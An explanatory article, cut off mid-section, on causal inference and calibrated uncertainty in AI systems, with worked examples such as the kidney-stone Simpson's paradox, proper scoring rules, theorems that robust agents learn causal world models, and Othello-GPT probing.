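# Causal understanding and honest uncertainty in AI systems, and how to test for them

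## What are causal knowledge and honest uncertainty?

Causal knowledge is knowledge of what brings about what. A doctor may know that people who take a certain drug have lower blood pressure than people who don't, without knowing whether the drug lowers it. To decide whether to prescribe the drug, the doctor needs to know its effect. Honest uncertainty means truthfully reporting how sure one is, including admitting when one does not know. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied both, and AI researchers now study them in learned systems, chiefly large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions such as running code or searching the web. People ask these systems for medical advice, forecasts and data analysis, and a confident mistake about causes can do harm in all three.

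A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting network can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a reliable assistant. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, human raters, another model, or an automatic check score the network's answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Any causal knowledge a model has, and any ability to judge its own reliability,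 comes from these two stages or from what it reads and does while in use.

### Causal models

Most of the research below uses the theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators developed starting in the 1990s. Its simplest object is the causal graph, a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The arrows never form a loop.

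Behind the graph stands a structural causal model (SCM). As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, an SCM has four parts: background variables $U$, which factors outside the model determine; the variables $V$ that the model explains; one function for each variable in $V$; and a probability distribution over $U$. Each function has the form

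$$V_i \leftarrow f_i(PA_i, U_i)$$

where $PA_i$ are the "parents" of $V_i$, its direct causes within the model, and $U_i$ is a noise term that stands for everything else. The left-pointing arrow replaces the equals sign because causation has a direction. Rain wets the grass, and wetting the grass does not make it rain. Definitions differ a little at the edges. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) takes the noise terms to be independent of one another, while Bareinboim and colleagues let them depend on one another, which is how hidden common causes enter a model.

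An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable from outside. In the SCM, this replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$, which cuts $X$ off from its usual causes and leaves every other equation unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to show how intervening differs from observing. $X$ is the sum of the dice and $Y$ is their difference, which is 0 with probability 1/6. Anyone who sees that the sum is 2 can conclude that both dice show 1, so $P(Y = 0 \mid X = 2) = 1$. If someone instead misreports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the dice themselves don't change, so $P(Y = 0 \mid do(X = 2))$ is still 1/6.

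Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note of his, sets out with everyday examples:

- *Association* (seeing): what does a symptom indicate about a disease? The typical expression is $P(y \mid x)$.
- *Intervention* (doing): if I take aspirin, will my headache go? Here the expression is $P(y \mid do(x))$.
- *Counterfactuals* (imagining otherwise): was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? This asks about $Y$ had $X$ been $x$, given that in fact $X$ was $x'$ and $Y$ was $y'$, and the notation is $P(y_x \mid x', y')$.

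Interventional questions are usually about the future, while counterfactual questions are about a particular past case. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds. The next section explains why the reverse is not true.

A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. In an imaginary population, a quarter of the people are naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all the resistant people have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients, but everyone without resistance dies if treated, whereas 30% of them would survive untreated.

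The drug looks excellent in observational data, where 74% of the patients who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody got it. The observed association has the opposite sign from the drug's effect because resistance makes patients more likely both to be treated (through its effect on blood pressure) and to survive. A common cause like this, which can make two variables vary together even if neither causes the other, is called a confounder. As an example outside medicine, Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim (2021), in *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*, cite a correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates, and suggest that richer countries with better schools have more of both.

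The counterfactual question is what share of the patients who got no drug and died would have lived had they taken it. To compute this, we keep only the settings of the background variables that fit what happened (no drug, death), replace the treatment equation with "drug", and rerun the model with those settings. The answer is about 2%, since almost everyone who died untreated lacked resistance. No experiment could measure this share directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened to those same patients if they had taken the drug.

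### The kidney-stone data

Real data can mislead in the same way. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared treatments for kidney stones, counting a treatment as a success if after three months the stones had gone or measured less than 2 mm. Treatment A is open surgery. Treatment B removes the stone through a small puncture. Each group had 350 patients, and Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, give the results by stone size:

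| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| B: puncture | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

B does better overall, but A does better with small stones and with large ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which the association in the whole population has the opposite sign to the association in every subgroup. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls it the Yule–Simpson paradox.

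There is nothing wrong with the arithmetic. An overall rate is an average of the two subgroup rates, and the two treatments had very different mixtures of patients. Doctors mostly kept open surgery for the hard cases, so that 75% of A's patients had large stones against 23% of B's:

$$A: \; 0.249 \times 93.1\% + 0.751 \times 73.0\% = 78.0\%$$

$$B: \; 0.771 \times 86.7\% + 0.229 \times 68.8\% = 82.6\%$$

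Stone size is a confounder here, since it influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. To find out what would happen if everybody had A, or everybody had B, we need to give both treatments the same mixture of patients. Write $X$ for the treatment, $Y = 1$ for success and $Z$ for stone size. The adjustment formula is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y = 1 \mid X = x, Z = z)\, P(Z = z)$$

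The ordinary conditional probability $P(Y = 1 \mid X = x)$ is the same sum with $P(Z = z \mid X = x)$ as the weights. So adjustment changes the weights and nothing else. Of the 700 patients 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, which gives

$$A: \; 0.51 \times 93.1\% + 0.49 \times 73.0\% = 83.3\%$$

$$B: \; 0.51 \times 86.7\% + 0.49 \times 68.8\% = 77.9\%$$

The five-point advantage of B has become a five-point advantage of A. (Zhang and colleagues get 78.2% for B because they round the subgroup rates before multiplying.)

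*The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) derives the formula from two things that an intervention leaves unchanged. The first is the proportion of patients who arrive with large stones. The second is the success rate of each treatment on each size of stone, which stays the same because the body responds to the operation and not to the reason for choosing it. The formula then follows from the rules of probability. The data must also include some patients with each stone size under each treatment, because otherwise there would be no success rate to put into the formula.

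The more general test is their back-door criterion. A set of variables is safe to adjust for if none of them is an effect of $X$ and holding them fixed blocks every path in the graph that connects $X$ to $Y$ and begins with an arrow into $X$. In the simplest graph of the kidney-stone study, the only such path is treatment ← stone size → outcome, and holding stone size fixed blocks it.

The first condition is easy to overlook. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a drug that changes blood pressure, which the investigators measure at the end of the study. Adjusting for blood pressure would be an error because it would remove part of the drug's effect. If we relabeled the columns of the kidney-stone table "low" and "high blood pressure after treatment" and kept the same counts, B would be the better choice instead of A, by 83% to 78%, provided that nothing else had influenced who got which treatment.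 Choosing the right table therefore requires knowing how the data arose.

The main doubt about the kidney stone study concerns the second condition. *Confounding*, a page on the website of the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, notes that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of operation and its success. We cannot tell from the table whether the conclusion would reverse again if someone had recorded this. Random assignment removes the worry, because a coin toss has no causes in common with the outcome, but the doctors in this study chose the operations themselves.

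A causal quantity is identifiable if one could compute it from the causal graph and unlimited data of the available kind. The effect of surgery is identifiable from the table above if stone size is the only confounder, but not if surgeons' experience also matters and nobody recorded it. Adding a million more patients recorded in the same way would not help. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) states the general principle that every causal conclusion from observational data relies on some causal assumption that those data cannot test. He adds that confounding has no purely statistical definition. A variable on the causal path from treatment to outcome correlates with both, just as a confounder does.

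### Scoring probabilities

Calibration is a measure of honest uncertainty. A forecaster, human or machine, is calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. With language models, the claim is very often that the answer the model has just given is correct.

Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to ten claims, split into two batches of five. Three claims in the first batch are true and one in the second is true, so four of the ten are true.

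| Forecaster | First five (3 true) | Last five (1 true) | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.245 | 0.742 |
| Base rate only | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Informed | 60% | 20% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 |

Lower is better in the last three columns. The first of them is expected calibration error. To calculate it, we sort the forecasts into bins of similar probability, find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the fraction of forecasts that came true, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. The overconfident forecaster has a gap of 0.3 on half of its forecasts and none on the other half, so its expected calibration error is 0.15.

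The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. The log score, as defined here, is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises confident errors more heavily. The Brier penalty for one forecast is at most 1, but the log penalty is infinite if the forecaster gave probability zero to something that then happens. Pretraining minimises this same log score, averaged over tokens.

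The middle row shows why calibration alone is a weak requirement. A forecaster who knows only that 40% of such claims are true, and answers "40%" every time, is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish likely claims from unlikely ones. The Brier score separates this forecaster from the informed one because it rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. The overconfident forecaster has that ability, but its overconfidence worsens its score slightly more than the ability improves it.

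Both the Brier score and the log score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what it actually believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose that someone believes a claim with probability $p$ and states $q$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$, so forecasting anything above or below $p$ increases the expected penalty. Not every sensible-looking score has this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a person who believed something at 60% would do best to say 100%. Expected calibration error is not proper either, as the success of the "40%" forecaster shows, and its value also depends on how the forecasts are binned.

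### Three meanings of "honest"

Researchers use "honest uncertainty" for at least three different properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

Calibration in this sense describes how a whole collection of statements compares with the world, so a single "70%" can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

A model expresses uncertainty faithfully when the confidence it states matches its internal confidence. Suppose that a model gets the same question twenty times and gives seven different answers, each with the words "I am certain". Its wording conceals its internal uncertainty, regardless of which answer is right. A model that is right on 80% of some test and attaches "80%" to every answer is calibrated on that test, but it is unfaithful if internally it is nearly sure of some answers and guessing at others. This distinction between faithfulness and calibration does not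 depend on the details of what counts as a network's internal state or how to measure it, which are hard questions for later sections.

Abstention is the willingness to decline to answer a question, or to say that the available information cannot settle it. A system that always abstained would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. How often a system should abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

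None of this guarantees truth. An analyst who had only the right-hand column of the kidney-stone table, and didn't know that doctors had sorted patients by stone size, might sincerely report that B works better and be mistaken. A model that has absorbed a widespread error from its training text, and states it with the confidence it has, is also honest but mistaken. More honesty would not correct either error, because the analyst needs a better causal picture and the model needs better information.

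### Why the two belong together

A decision needs both capacities at once. The usual theory of rational choice recommends the action $a$ with the highest expected value,

$$\sum_y P(y \mid do(a))\, u(y)$$

where $u(y)$ is how good the outcome $y$ would be. The probabilities in this sum are interventional, and they have to be about right.

Calibration as people normally measure it does not ensure that. A system that knows only which treatment each of the 700 kidney-stone patients had could predict a 78.0% chance of success for every A patient and 82.6% for every B patient, and it would be perfectly calibrated on these data. If the adjustment above is right, a hospital that gave everyone B because of these figures would see a success rate of about 78%, whereas giving everyone A would have achieved 83%. The forecasts would also stop being calibrated once people acted on them, because doing so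 would change the mix of patients that made them accurate.

Causal knowledge also depends on honest uncertainty, because causal claims easily go beyond what the data support. For example, surgery's adjusted advantage is 5.4 percentage points, but the two smallest cells have only 87 and 80 patients, so the standard 95% interval for sampling error runs from roughly −1 to +12 points. The data are therefore compatible with no advantage, even if stone size is the only confounder. More patients would narrow the interval, but it would still not account for the possibility that there are other confounders. A truthful answer to "which treatment works better?" would be something like "probably surgery, by about five points, if nothing besides stone size influenced both the choice and the result".

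*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a test of AI agents that analyse data, builds this requirement into its grading. An agent gets a table of data and a story from which it can work out the causal graph. Before it estimates the effect of a treatment, it has to decide whether that effect is identifiable. The agent could always compute some number from the table, but when the effect is not identifiable, it scores only if it abstains.

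## Can causal knowledge be learned from data or text at all?

The kidney-stone data support surgery only if we assume that stone size was the sole confounder. A theorem states precisely how widely causal conclusions depend on assumptions like this.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every SCM, complete knowledge of one of Pearl's three levels leaves questions at the higher levels open (the causal hierarchy theorem). Even if someone with unlimited observational data knew every probability $P(y \mid x)$ exactly, another SCM would fit all of them and give different answers about interventions. More observational data or faster computers wouldn't help, because both models produce identical observational data. Similarly, the results of every possible experiment would usually leave some counterfactual questions open.

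Two lights, $X$ and $Y$, can illustrate the step from seeing to doing. They are always both on or both off, each half of the time. $X$ may control $Y$, $Y$ may control $X$, or a hidden timer may control both. We cannot find out which by watching them. But when we turn $X$ on by hand, $Y$ will always be on if $X$ controls it, and will be on only half of the time otherwise.

To illustrate the step from doing to imagining, suppose a coin toss decides whether a patient gets a treatment ($X = 1$) or not ($X = 0$), and let $Y = 1$ mean that the patient survives. A second fair coin, $U$, stands for everything else about the patient. In model A, $Y = U$. In model B, $Y = X \text{ xor } U$, which is 1 when exactly one of $X$ and $U$ is 1.

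| | Model A: $Y = U$ | Model B: $Y = X$ xor $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Survival if nobody is treated, $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0))$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Survival if everybody is treated, $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an untreated survivor would have survived treatment, $P(Y_{X=1}=1 \mid X=0, Y=1)$ | 1 | 0 |

The treatment does nothing in model A, but in model B it saves every patient with $U = 0$ and kills every patient with $U = 1$. Under either model, a clinical trial would show 50% survival in both groups, and no other intervention on $X$ or $Y$ can distinguish the models. They differ on what would have happened if a patient who went untreated and survived had been treated. Such a patient must have $U = 1$, so with treatment they would have lived under model A and died under model B.

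The theorem holds for "almost every" SCM, but there are exceptions. If everyone who got a treatment in a trial survived and everyone else died, the trial would also settle the counterfactuals, because every patient would respond the same way. But this requires probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, and if we drew a model's probabilities at random, the chance of getting those values would be zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version with a different mathematical notion of "almost every". It shows that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a technical term for a negligibly small set.

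Causal inference is still possible. Given a causal graph, one can often use information from a lower level to answer a question at a higher one, as with the adjustment formula in the kidney stone example. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) shows exactly when this is possible.

### Causal facts in text

During pretraining, a language model only receives text and does not intervene on anything. The theorem does not rule out learning what interventions do from text. If the data were a table of altitudes and temperatures, the theorem would apply, and the table would not show which affects the other unless we added assumptions. But text also contains statements that air gets colder as one climbs, as well as reports of trials, repair manuals and explanations of mechanisms. A model that learns to predict such text may learn causal facts as statements.

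Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the theorem, and the altitude example is theirs. To make the idea exact, they define a *meta SCM*. One SCM is "meta" with respect to a second if observational data from the first can be used to answer interventional questions about the second. Their example uses the correlation between chocolate and Nobel prizes. Suppose that half of all countries are rich, that only rich countries can eat a lot of chocolate or win many prizes, and that each rich country does each with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Then a quarter of all countries win many prizes, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do, which suggests that eating more chocolate would help. Now add a second data source that produces descriptions of the causal graph, in which wealth points to both chocolate and prizes and there is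 no arrow between those two. Anyone who reads a description can answer an interventional question from observation alone, by working out that $P(\text{prizes} \mid do(\text{chocolate}))$ is still 1/4.

Zečević and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models "cannot be causal". They conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. On this view, the model has learned a correlation between the text of the question and the text of the answer, which exists because both derive from the same physical fact. The model would then be a parrot that recites causal knowledge without understanding it. The conjecture would also explain why models are sometimes wrong, since text contains false causal statements too.

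The conjecture says that models pick up many causal facts by reading and never do anything more. The first claim is hard to doubt, and it is true of people as well, few of whom have measured the temperature on a mountain at different heights. Zečević and colleagues admit that they have not proved the second, more ambitious claim. To prove it, they would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the training data and show that reciting those facts is the best strategy for reducing training error. They consider both steps practically infeasible, and they tested only whether the models' answers look like recited facts.

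Some of their own results don't fit the ambitious part well. When they asked GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, about causal chains between invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong", it answered all six questions correctly. Its training text almost certainly contained no facts about Quabs. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have included their test questions, because an earlier version of the paper was public, but they call this speculative. A more natural reading is that the model had learned a rule (if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C) and could apply it to new words. That is more than recitation, though one may still deny that it is understanding.

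*Causal Parrots* also responds to Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), who reported impressive accuracy for language models on the Tübingen pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of variables in which the solver must identify the cause. Zečević and colleagues argue that the models saw only the variables' names, not the measurements, so recall is enough to explain the result. They add that the collection's compilers do not guarantee that every answer is right. This is a fair objection to using the pairs as evidence of causal inference, but it does not show that models are incapable of it.

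*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) offers a different reply, separating knowledge of causal facts from the formal skill of inferring causes from correlations. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are uncorrelated, but each correlates with $C$. If there are no hidden common causes and no causal effects that cancel out exactly, then $A$ and $B$ must both be causes of $C$. If $C$ caused both, or stood between them in a chain, $A$ and $B$ would correlate. This reasoning is consistent with the hierarchy theorem because it uses assumptions that the correlations do not supply. A model could learn it from textbooks and then apply it to variables that nobody has written about. A later section discusses tests of whether models have learned it.

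In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) make an argument about counterfactuals that resembles the parrots argument. They treat the training data as containing only answers to factual questions, and infer that models cannot generalise to questions such as "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" The premise seems too strong, because histories, court judgments and mathematical proofs by contradiction contain a lot of reasoning from false suppositions, and a model can learn from them how to reason this way.

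Text, however, only passes on the experiments and assumptions of the people who wrote it. If nobody has done the relevant experiment or understood the mechanism, a system cannot distinguish model A from model B in the table above by reading more. It has to make assumptions or run experiments of its own to learn something new about causes.

### What an agent must have learned if it adapts well

The hierarchy theorem is about what data fail to determine, but an agent's success can also show what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

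They measure success by regret. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's decision for each thing it may observe, and $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. With $u$ for utility, as before, the regret of $\pi$ is

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[u] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[u]$$

so an agent with zero regret does as well as anyone could. The changes are interventions on the variables of the environment, such as fixing a variable at some value, shifting it by a constant or flipping it from yes to no. They also include lotteries in which one of several interventions happens at random. Richens and Everitt call such changes distributional shifts, and they assume the following:

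- The agent keeps its regret below $\delta$ under all of these shifts, including shifts in variables that it cannot observe.
- It learns which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever it needs to know here it would also need if it had to detect the shift by itself.
- Its decision does not change the environment variables on which its utility depends. Predicting a disease satisfies this condition, but treating one does not.
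- The environment matters to the choice. If one policy were best in all circumstances, the agent could follow it and know nothing.

The proof recovers the causal model by querying the agent with different shifts and recording its decisions. In a small example of our own, an agent bets on whether $Y$ will be 1. It wins one unit if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, and it sees neither $X$ nor $Y$ beforehand. We want to find $p = P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = 1))$, which we assume is more than 1/2. We tell the agent that with probability $q$ somebody will set $X$ to 1 and let $Y$ follow as usual, and that otherwise somebody will set $Y$ to 0. Then $Y$ will be 1 with probability $qp$, so the best bet changes from 0 to 1 at $qp = 1/2$. If we raise $q$ gradually and the agent changes its bet at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 1/(2 \times 0.625) = 0.8$.

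Next we do the same with $X$ set to 0. (If a probability is below 1/2, the lottery should set $Y$ to 1 instead of 0.) If the two probabilities differ, $X$ affects $Y$. If the arrow ran from $Y$ to $X$, setting $X$ would not affect $Y$, so the two probabilities would be equal. We can therefore infer the direction of causation from the agent's bets, which we could not do from observational data on $X$ and $Y$. The full proof applies this idea to the direct causes of the agent's utility, then to the causes of those causes, and so on up the graph.

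If the agent has no regret, the procedure recovers the whole graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the agent's utility. Like the hierarchy theorem, this holds for almost all environments. If the agent has some regret, the recovered probabilities contain errors, and for small $\delta$ the bound on these errors grows in proportion to $\delta$. In the betting example, a regret of up to 0.05 lets the agent choose the worse bet whenever the two bets differ by no more than 0.05 in expected winnings. The agent could then switch bets anywhere between $q = 0.594$ and $q = 0.656$, and our estimate of $p$ would lie between 0.76 and 0.84. Errors of this size can hide weak causal links, so the recovered graph may lack some arrows.

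This result does not conflict with the hierarchy theorem, because the agent's responses to interventions are second-level information. Together, the two results limit what training can achieve. Richens and Everitt consider a system that learns to predict a label from features that the label causes, as a disease causes symptoms. Data from one hospital do not show whether the disease causes the symptoms or the symptoms cause the disease. But correct predictions depend on this, since a predictor should respond differently when the disease becomes more common than when a new drug suppresses the symptoms. So no training method can guarantee good predictions under all such shifts from these data alone. Symptom records from other hospitals could help, even without diagnoses. If symptoms become more common after a change that affected only the disease, the disease must influence the symptoms.

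The theorem also changes the dispute over whether language models only parrot text, because its proof does not depend on whether the agent learned from experiments or from text. If a language model kept its regret low under a large set of shifts, including many that no text describes, its behaviour would encode a causal model. If it only recited its training text, it should fail on the shifts that the text did not cover.

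*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the earlier result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves things around in a factory. This removes the assumption that most obviously excluded real agents.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Robustness to new environments is a demanding requirement. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals in a single environment. In that paper, "world model" means an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Elsewhere, people use the term for things as different as video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World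 Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes.

The environment has finitely many states, it is possible to get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent sees the current state and does not randomise. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or several such sequences joined by "or", and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The symbol $\delta$ now stands for a relative failure rate: for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best achievable chance. From the choices of such an agent one can compute estimates $\hat{P}$ that satisfy

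$$\left|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,(1 - P(s' \mid s,a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 1/2 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even for an agent that reaches its goals only a tenth as often as possible ($\delta = 0.9$), the error is at most about 0.02 at the greater depth. The bound is less useful for rare transitions, because a small absolute error can exceed the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still represent unlikely events poorly.

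The proof again relies on choices between two options. Suppose we want to know how often a stiff door opens when the agent pushes it. We let the agent choose between two ways to reach its goal. It can step left and then push the door 20 times, succeeding if the door opens at most $k$ times, or step right and then push 20 times, succeeding if it opens more than $k$ times. Its first step shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If the true probability is 0.35, the door opens at most 6 times with probability 42% and at most 7 times with probability 60%. A perfect agent therefore steps right for every $k$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. Dividing the $k$ at which it switches by the number of pushes gives 7/20, or 0.35.

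The bound is useless for agents that look only one step ahead, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. Even if an agent is perfect at every goal concerning the very next state, we can't infer anything from it about the size of any transition probability, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state, not how likely. Short-sighted agents may still have world models, but their success doesn't prove that they do. If next-token prediction in pretraining is a short-sighted task, the same caution applies to it.

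The model that this theorem guarantees contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. If two features of a state change together at each step, the transition probabilities predict both without showing whether one affects the other. An agent can plan well without knowing this as long as nobody intervenes on one of the features. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

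*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. The agent may now randomise, provided that its failure rate is below 1/2. An agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half of the best success rate, and we would learn nothing from it. The agent also need not see the full state. Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the theorem applies even if the agent sees nothing at all. Such an agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough, and only its first step requires knowledge. The result depends on defining goals by the true states of the world, so that the agent can reach a goal without noticing. If we define goals by what the agent observes, it can perform perfectly without knowing the world. A penalty for slowness might also make the result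 false.

### From the theorems to real systems

Under both kinds of theorem, an agent's behaviour encodes a model if the agent is sufficiently competent. To apply them to a real system, we first have to establish that the system meets their demanding standard of competence.

An agent that faces few kinds of shifts needs little causal knowledge. If nothing in the betting example ever changes, the agent only needs to know whether $Y$ is usually 1, and an association is enough for that. If people only ever intervene on $X$, it needs to know how $Y$ responds to $X$, but not what causes $X$. A medical system that performs well in the hospitals that supplied its training data may likewise rely on correlations that hold there. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model, but they do not prove how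 much.

Narrow competence is a similar problem. A real agent may be excellent at some goals and hopeless at others, and a single goal at which it always fails makes $\delta = 1$ and the error bound useless. The recovery procedure may work better in practice than in this worst case. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still estimated the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny. An agent that fails the test of competence may also still have a good world model, since it might just plan badly.

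The most important objection concerns what "contains" means. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), argues that a world model usually means a part of a mind that the rest of the mind consults, whereas the 2024 theorem is entirely about behaviour. It compares the theorem to the classic result that anyone whose bets satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising a utility function. We can compute that function from the bets, but it doesn't follow that the person's mind contains a representation of it. Richens and colleagues concede the point for their own theorem, which shows that the policy encodes a model but not that the agent uses one to plan.

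For example, an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, and we could extract the transition probabilities from it, even though no part of the table would be a model of the world. A capable system is unlikely to use such a table because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, and no network could store a separate answer for each. It would need something more compact, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. But this argument about size is not part of the theorems, and a collection of rules of thumb that works in most cases would be compact too. To find out whether a trained network has a model or rules of thumb, researchers need to examine its internal activity as well as its choices.

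## Do trained networks contain a model of what produces their data?

Researchers usually test whether a network has learned a model of its world or only rules of thumb by training a small network on data from a world they know completely, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system. The network receives only sequences that this world produced. Because researchers know the true state behind each sequence, they can check whether the network represents it.

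### Decoding a state and editing it

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, and the network had to predict the next one. The training data didn't include the board, the disc colours or the rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of positions. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

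They then used probes to examine the network's activations, the numbers each layer outputs as it processes an input. A probe is a smaller model that takes these activations and predicts something about the world, here whether a given square is empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A slightly more flexible probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later explained why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white, and a linear probe can read the board in that form.

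Successful decoding does not show that the network uses the board. The moves determine the board, so a flexible probe might be computing the board itself from any network that retains the moves. The comparison with an untrained network makes this less likely. But even if the trained network computes the board, it might predict moves without using it. In Pearl's hierarchy, a probe finds an association between the activations and the board, and the list of moves is a common cause of the activations and the network's prediction. We need to intervene on the board representation to learn whether it affects the prediction.

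Li and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They gave the network an unfinished game and ran it as far as a middle layer.
2. They picked one square, say a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there.
3. They let the network continue, repeating the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers otherwise partly restored the original disc.
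4. They compared the predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

On average, the predictions contained 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves that the network predicted and legal ones that it missed. Without the edit, the average would have been 2.68. When the researchers edited the activations to represent boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This result is especially convincing because the network cannot have learned how to respond to such boards by copying games that contained them.

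The finding holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features.

### Different histories, the same state

Another approach is to look for contradictions in the network's predictions, without examining its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They first show why it is not enough to check that a network's next step is legal. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where the players keep dropping discs until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because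 columns are rarely full.

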